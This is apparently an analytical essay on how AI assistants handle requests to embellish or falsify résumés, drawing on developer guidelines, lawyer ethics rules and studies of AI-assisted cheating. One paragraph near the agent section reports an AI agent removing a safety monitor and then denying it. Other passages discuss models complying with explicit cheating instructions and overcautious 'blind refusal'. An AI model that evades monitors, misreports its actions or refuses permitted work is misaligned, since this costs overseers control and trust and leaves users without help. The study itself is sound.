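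The argument from ignorance also fails once Joan says that her title was "Data Assistant". The true title is then in the conversation, so the assistant can see that the new one is false without investigating. It doesn't matter much here whether a language model can know things the way a person does.

Joan's autonomy doesn't settle the matter either. She is entitled to decide which jobs to apply for and how to describe her career, but the hiring decision belongs to the employer. Unlike the tobacco company's customers, who know they are buying cigarettes, the employer doesn't know that the title is false, so Joan is interfering with the employer's choice.

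### If the assistant weighs harm to others separately

On Anthropic's view, the assistant should be honest in everything it tells Joan. It shouldn't say that "Data Manager" is an accurate title when it isn't, or promise that employers never check. Whether it should write the title for her depends instead on the likely harm to other people.

The main advantage of this position is that it can distinguish cases that a general ban on helping with falsehoods would treat alike. Novelists, teachers and actors all need false statements, as does an employer who wants practice résumés with planted errors to train its recruiters. These are harmless because nobody ends up with a false belief that they would object to. A fake nursing license could get someone killed. An assistant that considers harm can help with the practice résumés and refuse the license without deciding whether either one is a "lie".

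Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They also say that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in. Writing the false title for Joan falls between the two. The assistant doesn't deceive the employer directly, but it gives much more specific help than a class does, and it does so knowing that the title is false.

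The problem with weighing harm is that a single false title rarely seems to matter. If it raises Joan's chance of getting a job by 1 percentage point, there is a 99 percent chance that it doesn't change who gets hired. Joan also badly needs work, so an assistant that considered only her case might well decide to help.

But an assistant gives the same kind of answer to everyone who asks. Suppose a million people a year tell it their true title and ask for a false one. If it always agrees, and each false title raises the applicant's chance by 1 percentage point, then

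1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

jobs a year go to someone who wouldn't otherwise have got them. Some of the people who lose out will have inflated their own titles, but many will be honest. A human résumé writer with 50 clients a year would change the outcome about once every two years if all of them asked for this.

Refusing wouldn't prevent all 10,000 wrong hires, because users can change a title themselves in a few seconds. If 90 percent of them do so after a refusal, the assistant prevents 100,000 false titles and about 1,000 wrong hires. It might prevent a larger share of invented interview stories, since a convincing story is much harder to write than a job title.

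Scale also multiplies the assistant's mistakes. Suppose another 5 million people ask for an honest change of title, like the Data Ninja, and the assistant wrongly refuses 2 percent of them. It would then fail to help 100,000 people it should have helped, as many as the false titles it prevents. Losing a job is much worse than having to edit a line yourself, so the refusals may still be worth it, but that depends on how well the assistant can tell the two kinds of request apart.

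These numbers are invented, but they show that an assistant has to assess the harm of a whole policy, not just of helping Joan. Anthropic's document allows for this, since the breadth of a harm is one of the factors Claude should weigh, and Claude's own honesty standards are strict partly because it talks to so many people. An assistant that weighs harm this way is much less likely to agree to Joan's request.

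### If the assistant is a co-author

A third position is that the honesty norm applies to both Joan and the assistant, because they write the résumé together. The employer forms a false belief by reading words that the assistant chose. If a friend had helped Joan write them, knowing that they were false and how she would use them, we would call the friend complicit. People who help with a deception share responsibility for it, even when it does little damage.

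The rules for American lawyers take a similar approach. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may explain the legal consequences of what the client is considering. So a lawyer could tell Joan what might happen if she claims a false title on a signed form, but couldn't prepare the form for her if that would assist a fraud.

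Lawyers don't have to investigate every client, because the rule depends on actual knowledge. But a court or disciplinary body can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and the same ethics committee said in a 2020 opinion that a lawyer must ask questions when the facts she already has suggest a high probability of crime or fraud. She can't protect herself by choosing not to find out. An assistant would be in a similar position if it noticed that the résumé Joan uploaded says "Data Assistant" but her draft letter says "Data Manager". Joan may have a good explanation, and the assistant can't know without asking.

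The comparison has limits. The lawyers' rule covers crime and fraud, not every untruth. Lawyers also have far fewer clients than an assistant has users, and they can lose their license for breaking the rules. Professional résumé writers do work closer to an AI assistant's, but they don't need a license. Trade associations such as the National Résumé Writers' Association have codes of ethics, but these bind only their members, and membership is voluntary. Résumé writers also rely on the client's account of her own career and usually can't check it. At most, anyone could reasonably require them to leave out claims they know are false and ask about claims that seem implausible.

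The co-author view is implausible if taken literally. If the résumé were Claude's own statement, all of Claude's honesty standards would apply to it, including the one against selective emphasis. Claude couldn't move Joan's best project to the top or leave out the certificate she never finished. It couldn't write "I am excited about this role" without some evidence that she was. That would rule out honest impression management, which is what most people want help with. Employers expect a résumé to make the applicant's best case, and Claude is helping Joan make hers.

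The narrower claim about complicity survives this objection. An assistant can help Joan present her best case, as an advocate would, and still refuse to write a definite claim that the conversation shows to be false. This also fits Anthropic's rule about deceptive artifacts. The complicity view still differs from the harm-based view when almost nobody could be hurt. Suppose Joan is the only applicant for an unpaid position organizing a neighborhood book sale, and she wants to be a "former manager" because it sounds nicer. Someone who cares only about harm might help her, while someone who cares about complicity would still object, though not very strongly.

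Both views also have to deal with users who learn to hide the truth. If Joan admits that her title was "Data Assistant", the assistant refuses to write "Data Manager". Lena, who had the same title, says she was a manager and gets the résumé she wants. The assistant has in effect punished Joan for being honest with it. Lawyers have the same problem with clients who lie to them, and nobody thinks that lawyers should solve it by helping honest clients deceive others. But discouraging users from being honest is a real drawback, because an assistant can give much better advice to people who tell it the truth.

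Anthropic's separation of the assistant's honesty from Joan's seems the most defensible position, provided that the assistant considers harm across everyone who makes the same request and treats knowingly writing a false claim as in itself a reason not to help. The user-only view is right about claims the assistant has no reason to doubt, but it is much weaker when Joan has already told the assistant the truth.

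### Delegation makes it easier to cheat

These arguments assume that Joan would make the same claims whether she wrote the résumé herself or had help. But experiments suggest that people are more willing to cheat when a machine does it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

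In one task, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2." They could choose which examples to train the machine on, some of which were honest and some dishonest. Or they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

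About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, about 75 percent were honest. When they used the dial, only 12 to 16 percent were. Participants who chose the training examples fell between the rule writers and the dial users.

The dial may have led to more cheating because people could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Its settings between the two extremes also made it easy to cheat a little. The game was played for small sums that came out of a research budget, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many job applicants would cheat. But the pattern is relevant to résumés. "Change my title to Data Manager" is like an explicit rule, while "make me look as qualified as possible for this job" is like the dial. Takano's rewriting experiment showed that an ordinary request to tailor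 a résumé can produce false claims even if the applicant never mentions any.

This is some evidence for OpenAI's requirement that users give an explicit instruction before the assistant misleads anyone. If Joan has to type out the lie she wants, she may decide not to ask for it. But even the people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported the numbers themselves, and once Joan gives the instruction, the employer gets the same false title.

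In other studies, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model to carry out. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. On the die task, human agents complied with 42 percent of requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

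GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these results are weak evidence about how current assistants behave. They do show that replacing a human helper with a machine can remove an obstacle to dishonesty. Someone who wants a false résumé from a professional writer has to ask a person who might refuse or disapprove, but an assistant that always complies removes that obstacle. Köbis and colleagues found that instructions to the model could reduce its compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Prohibiting the specific kind of cheating worked better than a general reminder to be ethical. By the same logic, "do not state a job title that the user has said is false" should work better than "be honest", though nobody in these studies tested this on résumés.

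### When an agent applies for the user

So far, Joan has read the résumé and sent it herself. An AI agent can also search for jobs, fill in application forms and answer employers' emails. When it does, she no longer decides whether to adopt the assistant's words as her own.

If Joan approves a set of answers and the agent copies them into a form, she is still the one making the claims. Problems begin when the form includes a question she hasn't answered, such as how many people she has managed. The agent can stop and ask her, leave the question blank, or guess. If it guesses, it may send the employer a made-up answer that she didn't ask for and had no chance to notice.

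Even a low error rate adds up quickly. Suppose the agent applies for 200 jobs overnight, each form has 10 such questions, and 1 percent of its answers are false. The chance that a form contains at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

so about 19 employers receive false information by morning. Many forms also ask the applicant to confirm that she has checked her answers. If the agent ticks that box for Joan while she is asleep, the confirmation is false even when every answer on the form is true.

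The rules change more when the agent writes to an employer in its own name. Suppose a recruiter emails to ask what Joan's last job was, and the agent replies, "I'm Joan's AI assistant. She was a Data Manager." Askell and colleagues say that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive "anyone it's interacting with", which includes the recruiter. The reply can't be a performative assertion either, because both sides would have to know that it isn't meant as the truth, and only Joan and the agent know that the title is false. Joan's request kept the false title on the résumé from being Claude's lie, but it doesn't excuse the agent's reply to the recruiter.

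An agent that writes as Joan, without revealing that it is an AI, is harder to classify. The claim about the title might still be Joan's, as it is on the résumé, but the recruiter also has a false belief about who is writing. This may be harmless if the message only confirms an interview time, as when a human assistant answers an executive's email. It is different if the recruiter asks whether she is talking to Joan herself. Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to have Claude claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks. Askell and colleagues state this rule in a passage about protecting users, but the reasons for it apply equally to a recruiter.

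OpenAI's 2025 default against misleading third parties also covers the recruiter. But that version of the Spec doesn't make the rule stricter when the assistant speaks to the third party directly, so Joan's explicit instruction could still override it. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version prohibits the model from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that may not send a false license number therefore can't have a second agent send it, but the rule doesn't stop an agent from delegating something it is allowed to do itself.

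Lawyers face a stricter rule when they speak for a client than when they only give advice. Under the *Model Rules*, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, whatever the client wants. The official commentary adds that a lawyer can misrepresent something by incorporating or affirming another person's statement that the lawyer knows is false. By that standard, an agent that could see Joan's true title couldn't excuse writing "She was a Data Manager" by saying that it was only passing on what Joan had told it to say.

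Under the same commentary, however, what a party says it would accept as a settlement isn't ordinarily a statement of material fact, because of the conventions of negotiation. This is close to Carson's argument about bluffing, and it would let a lawyer say that Joan won't take less than $85,000 when she would take $80,000. An agent following Claude's rule against white lies could ask for $85,000, argue that Joan is worth it, and decline to reveal her minimum, but it shouldn't invent one. Joan might reasonably feel that she has hired a weaker negotiator, but an employer who knew that the agent never lied would have more reason to believe what it said about her.

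None of this lets Joan blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned an airline rather than a job seeker. But it would be strange if Joan could send an agent to 200 employers, accept the best offer, and disown whatever the agent had said to get it.

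Joan can take responsibility for what an agent says only if she can find out what it said. The agent may not give her an accurate account if she asks. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent it was running had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it. An agent that applies for jobs should therefore keep copies of every form and message it sends, so that Joan can read what employers read instead of relying on the agent's summary.

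## How should an assistant handle a request to embellish?

People often ask an assistant for a line on their résumé without telling it whether the line is true. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples from undergraduates. One wanted "a bullet point about me using agile software development cycle at an internship" (agile is a way of building software in short stages). Another pasted in a line about tutoring younger students and asked ChatGPT to "make this longer for a resume". The first student may have worked this way every day, or may only have seen the word in a job advertisement. The second student's line can't get much longer without new facts, which only the student knows.

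When asked to embellish, an assistant can usually do better than agreeing or refusing if it works out what kind of claim is involved and considers its other options. Refusing all such requests would make it useless, and filling the gaps with whatever sounded impressive would produce the kind of false claims that Takano counted.

### What to consider, and in what order

The assistant should first consider whether the claim is true. If Joan's account supports it and the wording doesn't suggest something false, the assistant should write it and can skip everything below. If nothing in the conversation bears on the claim, the assistant should usually take her word. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people had sent the same message. Of 1,000 students who ask for a line about using agile methods at an internship, most presumably did, so the assistant should write the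 line and leave blanks for any details it doesn't have.

If the claim is false or doubtful, it matters whether a reader would rely on it. Employers rarely choose whom to interview because an applicant is "passionate about data", but they do rely on job titles, dates and named skills.

Whether the employer can check a claim mostly affects who bears the risk. A false certificate is easy to expose, so it is dangerous for Joan. If the employer can't check the claim, more of the risk falls on the employer and on honest applicants. Employers can't check most claims. In the experiment reported in *Better Together*, applicants for a programming job listed 23 skills on average, and the AI interview tested three. So an assistant shouldn't be more lenient about a claim just because nobody is likely to check it.

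The assistant should next consider who would be hurt, and how badly. A fatal overdose is permanent, unlike a bad database query, which a colleague can fix in an afternoon. The harm to Joan counts too, since she could lose her job.

The assistant should also consider whether Joan asked for the claim. If the assistant added it, she hasn't yet chosen to make it, so her autonomy is no reason to keep it. The assistant should take the claim out or ask her to confirm it, even if it looks harmless.

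Finally, the assistant's response depends on whether Joan knows the claim is false. She may think her SQL is advanced because her colleagues know none, and telling her what employers usually mean by "advanced" may solve the problem. If she already knows the claim is false, explaining this won't help, and the assistant has to decide whether to write "advanced" for her.

### Six possible responses

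| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Comply | The claim is true, or Joan says it is and nothing contradicts her |
| Comply and flag | The wording is defensible, but a reader might take it to mean more, or it could cause Joan trouble later |
| Ask for the facts | The line needs a detail that only Joan has |
| Offer the strongest true version | The claim goes too far, but there is something real behind it |
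| Decline one line and do the rest | One definite claim is false, and the rest of the application is fine |
| Decline altogether | The whole task depends on the deception, or the false claim could seriously hurt someone |

Asking for facts is different from asking about motives. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says a model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should do the calculation instead of asking whether the user plans to build one. "How many people were on your team?" doesn't break this rule, because the assistant needs the answer to write a good line whatever Joan's motives are. "Is that really true?" is more like an accusation, and it wouldn't expose a lie, since a liar would say yes.

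Questions also take up Joan's time. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary clarifying questions as one way to be overcautious, at least for simple tasks that an agent carries out. If the assistant can make a sensible guess, it can write the line on that basis and tell Joan what it assumed.

### From stronger verbs to an invented degree

Suppose Joan asks for stronger verbs. This is ordinary editing, but a stronger verb can change what she claims to have done. "Helped with reports" can become "wrote reports" only if she wrote them. If she has explained who did what, the assistant can comply: "I've used 'wrote' for the two reports you did alone and 'contributed to' for the one you shared." If she hasn't, it can ask what she did and replace "helped with" with something more specific.

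Next, she wants her best project at the top. The assistant should simply move it there. The only risk is the dates, because "2023–2024" makes four months look like a year or more. A good reply would be, "Your project now comes first, since the employer is looking for leadership. I've added months to the dates so nobody misreads how long it lasted."

Joan was dismissed from one of her jobs after missing two reporting deadlines and would rather not mention the dismissal. A résumé doesn't normally explain why a job ended, so the assistant can leave the reason out and tell her that she may be asked for it later: "I've listed the job without saying why you left. If the application form asks, you'll need to answer truthfully." Leaving out the whole job is more doubtful. It may be reasonable if the job was short and irrelevant, but not if the employer would want to know about it or has asked for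 a complete history.

Suppose the form asks whether an employer has ever dismissed Joan, and she wants to answer "No". The assistant should decline to write that and suggest a true answer: "I can't put 'No', because you told me they dismissed you. You could write, 'Yes, after I missed two reporting deadlines.' If you plan your work differently now, I can add a sentence about that once you tell me what changed." It shouldn't make up a lesson she learned, even though a story about personal growth would sound better.

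"Led a team" is true if the other two people on a user's three-person project took direction from her, but a reader might imagine a team of ten. The assistant can add the number and state its assumption: "I've written 'Led a three-person team on a four-month project', assuming the other two reported to you on it. If you were equals, 'coordinated' would be more accurate." The specific version may also be more persuasive because it gives an interviewer something to ask about.

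"Advanced SQL" needs a different answer, because Joan has said she writes only basic queries, and only occasionally. The strongest true version depends on what those queries do, so the assistant could say, "I'd keep 'basic' here, because an interviewer could ask you to combine several tables. What have you used SQL for? If it was monthly sales reports, for example, 'SQL (basic queries for monthly sales reports)' would be more informative than 'SQL' alone." If she turns out to combine tables every week, "advanced" becomes a matter of opinion, and the assistant can use it but warn her that some employers expect more. If she can't go beyond the basics and still insists on "advanced", the assistant should finish the rest and leave that word for her to type.

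Joan may also be worrying about a requirement that doesn't matter much. Abhinav points out that job descriptions often differ from the actual job, because someone assembled them from templates or copied an earlier advertisement. The assistant can't tell which requirements are real, but it can suggest that she apply with the skills she has instead of assuming she has to match every line.

Joan has completed half of the course for her certificate, so the assistant could tell her, "I can't list the certificate as earned, but 'Coursework in data analysis' is accurate. If you're still enrolled, I can write 'in progress' and give the date you expect to finish." The offer depends on her enrollment because "in progress" would be false if she had given up on the course.

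An invented degree has no true version for the assistant to offer instead, but the assistant can still help with everything else. OpenAI's Spec has a similar example in which a user wants an advertisement for a roommate who is fun, active and not white. The model writes the advertisement without the racial exclusion and tells the user it left that out. Joan's assistant could reply, "I've left out the degree because you don't have one. The rest is ready. If the job ad accepts equivalent experience, I can write a short paragraph on how yours compares."

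### Three harder cases

Suppose an employer sends Joan a personality test and she asks the assistant to fill it in. The assistant can't know whether "I finish what I start" is true of her, so it could only guess even if she asked it to answer as she would. If it gave the ideal answers instead, they would describe an imaginary employee. The employer relies on the answers being Joan's and can't easily check that they are.

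The assistant should decline to choose the answers, but it can explain the wording, which may help someone taking the test in a second language. It could say, "The employer wants to know how you see yourself, so I can't pick the answers, but I can explain any unclear statements you paste in." Explaining which trait each statement measures is more doubtful, because it helps the user fake answers as much as it helps them understand the statements. If Joan chooses every answer and needs help only with entering them, perhaps because of a disability, the assistant can fill in the form.

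Some applicants use an assistant during the interview. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) studied interviews that applicants record for an AI system to assess. In comments collected from Reddit, 26 users described using external aids to get through these interviews, and one comment mentioned people using "ChatGPT or notes". Some who described deceptive strategies said they were desperate. The researchers don't endorse these practices, but they suggest that people look for workarounds when a system seems rigid or opaque.

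In a live interview, Joan would mislead the interviewer by using answers the assistant supplies, even if every sentence were true, because he thinks he is hearing how she explains her work and responds to a new question. Her own notes are usually harmless, and captions or a translation may be fine if the interviewer knows about them, but answers that appear secretly on her screen are not. The assistant could say, "I can't give you answers during the interview unless the employer allows it. Before it starts, I can help you turn your project into a two-minute answer." If the assistant can't tell whether the interview is real or practice, it should give Joan the benefit of the doubt, because practicing is a good reason to ask.

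Suppose Joan is short of money and wants to apply for a nursing job with a false license. The assistant should decline to help with the whole application, not just the line about the license. She can't lawfully do the job without a license, so even a better description of her teamwork would help her get a position in which she could kill someone. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models to refuse once a user has indicated an intent to do something illicit, even if they would have given the same help in another context. It also says they shouldn't decline in one sentence and then provide the help under a different description.

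An assistant can still be useful when it refuses, for example by saying, "I can't help with this application, because patients would depend on a license you don't have. If you want to work in care, I can look for jobs that don't require one, or explain how people qualify." But the assistant should make sure it has understood the facts. A nurse who qualified abroad and is waiting for a local license isn't lying about her training, and the assistant can help her describe her qualifications and the status of her license accurately.

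### How to raise a concern without lecturing

A warning works best if it is about a particular line and gives Joan something she can use. The assistant could say in one sentence, "Interviewers may ask for an example of advanced SQL, so I'd keep 'basic.'" A lecture on honesty, the consequences of exaggeration and her values would probably repeat what she has heard before, and she still wouldn't know what to write.

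Once the assistant has raised the concern, it should drop it. If Joan keeps a defensible phrase, the assistant shouldn't repeat the warning with the next draft, though it should point out any new false claim in a sentence. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to comply with a request while honestly expressing disagreement, and they list unrequested moralizing among the faults they want it to avoid. Similarly, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's October 2026 Spec allows the model to raise considerations that a user might have overlooked, such as the chance that she will regret sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision.

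The assistant can put several small flags in one list under the draft, such as "I kept 'basic' next to SQL" or "I assumed you led the project." Abhinav's résumé tool already tracks where each piece of text came from but doesn't yet show this to the user. Takano recommends highlighting changes and automatically checking for missing qualifiers, which human reviewers often overlook. Joan could then check the doubtful lines in a minute or two.

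When the assistant has to withhold something, the wording affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each rate eight chatbot responses, which ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. The researchers gave participants either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Offering general information without the actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

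Unfortunately, these partial answers were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues describe this as creating an "illusion of compliance". An assistant that did the same with Joan's résumé would leave out the certificate and let her think the draft was complete, and she might not notice until after she had sent it. This would also conflict with Anthropic's rule that Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but must be open that it isn't helping.

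The study suggests that useful content softens a refusal, and other research supports this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that Wester and colleagues found people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested something else. None of these studies tested the combination Joan needs, where the assistant gives real help and plainly says what it left out.

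In Zheng and colleagues' study, people's reactions to a response depended much more on whether it matched their expectations than on why they had asked. A résumé tool might therefore annoy fewer people if it explained at the start that it would use only facts they had given it.

People liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with malicious motives. Joan, too, may be delighted with a résumé that lists a certificate she never earned. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant handles these requests well.

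### Being too cautious and being too compliant

An overcautious assistant probably does the most damage to applicants who undersell themselves, because an assistant that reacts to signs of doubt will tend to refuse the people who express it. A modest person may write "I only helped a bit" about a project she practically ran, and she needs an assistant that asks what she did. Someone with little experience may need help showing why a summer job is relevant. Someone writing in a second language may ask the assistant to "make my level look better" when she only wants her grammar corrected. A confident liar will state that he was a manager, and nothing in the conversation will contradict him. These are inferences, since none of the studies described here measured whose requests assistants refuse.

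Applicants whose assistant refuses to help them also compete against people who got help. In Cui and colleagues' data from Freelancer.com, 64.6 percent of people with access to the site's writing tool used it at least once, and the tool helped write 16.8 percent of all cover letters after its launch. Even if employers discount polished letters, an applicant who was refused help may look careless by comparison.

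Assistants can also be too quick to defend a rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. Suppose an application form asks whether Joan is pregnant. An assistant that treats all withholding of information as dishonest would side with an employer that may have no right to ask. The assistant should instead help Joan decline to answer and tell her that the question may be illegal where she lives.

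On the other hand, an assistant that complies too readily harms honest rivals and employers, and sometimes Joan herself. Askell and colleagues suggest a "dual newspaper test" for weighing both kinds of error. One imaginary reporter is writing about harm done by AI assistants, and the other about assistants that are preachy and paternalistic. A reply that neither would want to write about is probably reasonable. The test is useful, but it doesn't help when every possible reply would give one of them something to write about.

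A rough calculation can help with that. Suppose that wrongly refusing to write a true claim does 1 unit of harm, writing a false one does 10, and asking a question costs 0.05 because it takes up the user's time. Suppose also that half of the people whose claim is false correct it when the assistant asks, and that the assistant then writes whatever they tell it. If q is the chance that the claim is false, the average costs are:

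| Response | Average cost | If q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | 10q | 0.50 |
| Ask first | 0.05 + 5q | 0.30 |
| Refuse | 1 − q | 0.95 |

With these numbers, the assistant should write the claim if the chance that it is false is less than 1 percent, ask if the chance is between 1 and about 16 percent, and refuse above that. It can tolerate more doubt when a false claim would do less harm. If the harm is only 2 units, for example, it should write the claim up to 5 percent and ask up to about 48 percent.

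These penalties are guesses, and the result depends on people answering honestly. If nobody ever corrected a false claim when asked, asking would always be worse than writing the claim without asking. The penalty for refusing falls below 1 unit if the assistant offers a good true alternative, which makes it easier to justify declining a single line.

Takano's experiment suggests that a factual alternative can be nearly as useful. Rewrites under the strict instructions kept 99.2 percent of the applicants' true claims, compared with 97.6 percent under the ordinary prompt. They averaged 4.77 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.91 for the ordinary rewrites, which scored higher partly because they included made-up qualifications. Nobody checked these scores against human ratings, and nearly all of them were high, so there could be smaller differences in quality that they didn't capture. But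 there is no sign in the scores that stricter rules produced résumés with less substance.

### Won't Joan just lie without help?

The user might lie without the assistant's help, especially if the lie is as easy as typing "advanced". That is a good reason not to make a fuss over one word, but a weaker reason to write her a false interview story, which is harder to make up alone.

The objection also assumes that people who ask for a lie would tell it themselves. In Köbis and colleagues' first die-roll study, about 5 percent of participants cheated when they reported the numbers themselves, and about 25 percent did when they wrote rules for a machine. If the 5 percent would also have cheated through the machine, then about four-fifths of the people who told it to cheat wouldn't have cheated on their own, and a machine that refused could have prevented up to that share of the cheating.

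That share is probably much smaller for résumés. The die-roll participants could earn at most 60 cents, while a job is worth thousands of dollars, and years before ChatGPT existed, most people in Henle and colleagues' surveys admitted to embellishing their résumés. Still, the objection holds only if the share is close to zero, which nobody has shown.

A user could also switch to an assistant that will embellish. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. One company's refusals will therefore prevent less deception if its competitors comply, and every company has a commercial reason to comply.

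A good refusal may reduce the damage even if the user still lies. If the assistant has given Joan a strong, truthful résumé, she has less to gain from adding a false line. She also has to write that line and make it consistent with her cover letter and interview answers on her own. It seems plausible that this would deter some people, but it needs testing.

### How do current assistants respond?

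Apparently no one has published a test of how current assistants answer requests like Joan's. Takano's experiment measured what a model adds when nobody asks for anything false, which is a separate problem. The closest evidence comes from requests for other kinds of dishonesty, and all of it involves models that companies have since replaced.

Köbis and colleagues gave four models 55 human-written instructions to cheat as much as possible on the die-roll task. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. An explicit ban on misreporting worked better than a general reminder. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating wherever the ban appeared, but the other three still mostly cheated when it was in the developer's instructions, though not when it came at the end of the user's request. This suggests that a company building a résumé tool should test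 the placement of its instructions as well as their wording.

Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how AI models respond to requests related to academic fraud. Some requests were blatant, such as asking how to submit terrible papers under a competitor's name. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once, but did less well in longer conversations. Grok-4 sometimes resisted, but once, when asked for a machine learning paper with invented results, it drafted one with fake data and labeled it fictional.

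This test is useful for résumés mainly because it included longer conversations. Joan can reply that everyone exaggerates, that she needs the job, or that she only wants to see what the line would look like. But an assistant that refuses to sabotage a scientist's reputation may still write "advanced SQL" on Joan's résumé, so we can't use that refusal to predict how it will handle her request.

A proper test could start from Takano's materials, which list what each imaginary applicant has and hasn't done. Each request should have several versions with the same wording but different facts. For instance, a user asks the assistant to give her job title as "Data Analyst". In one version, her company called her a "Data Ninja" and she analyzed data all day. In another, she only typed in other people's figures. In a third, she says nothing about her work. A good assistant would write the title in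 the first version, offer a true alternative in the second, and either take her word or ask a short question in the third.

The matched versions are necessary because a single score is easy to game. An assistant could avoid writing false claims by refusing every request, or avoid refusing true ones by agreeing to every request. The researchers should report both error rates, along with how often the assistant left something out without saying so, how much of each reply was a warning, and whether it added any false claims of its own. Experienced résumé writers should answer the same requests to show how a careful human would do. Recruiters could judge borderline phrases such as "advanced" without knowing who wrote them.

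The test should also vary how the user writes. The same true request could come from someone confident, someone modest and someone with imperfect English. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 10 percent of the true requests in one style and 5 percent in another. The researchers would need about 435 independent replies for each style to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That many replies are easy to generate with a language model, but the researchers would need many different requests, because repeating a few of them hundreds of times would mostly measure how the model responds to those few.

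Testing the objection that refused users lie anyway would require real people whose records are known. Researchers could pay participants to do a few short tasks, record how well they did, and then invite them to apply for a better-paid job with an assistant's help. The assistant would write whatever one group asked for, flatly refuse to write false claims for a second group, and offer a third group the strongest true version instead. The researchers would then compare the submitted applications with the records. If all three groups submitted equally many false claims, the objection would be right, at least for stakes of that size. If the third group submitted the fewest, that would be good evidence for offering a true alternative instead of a flat refusal.
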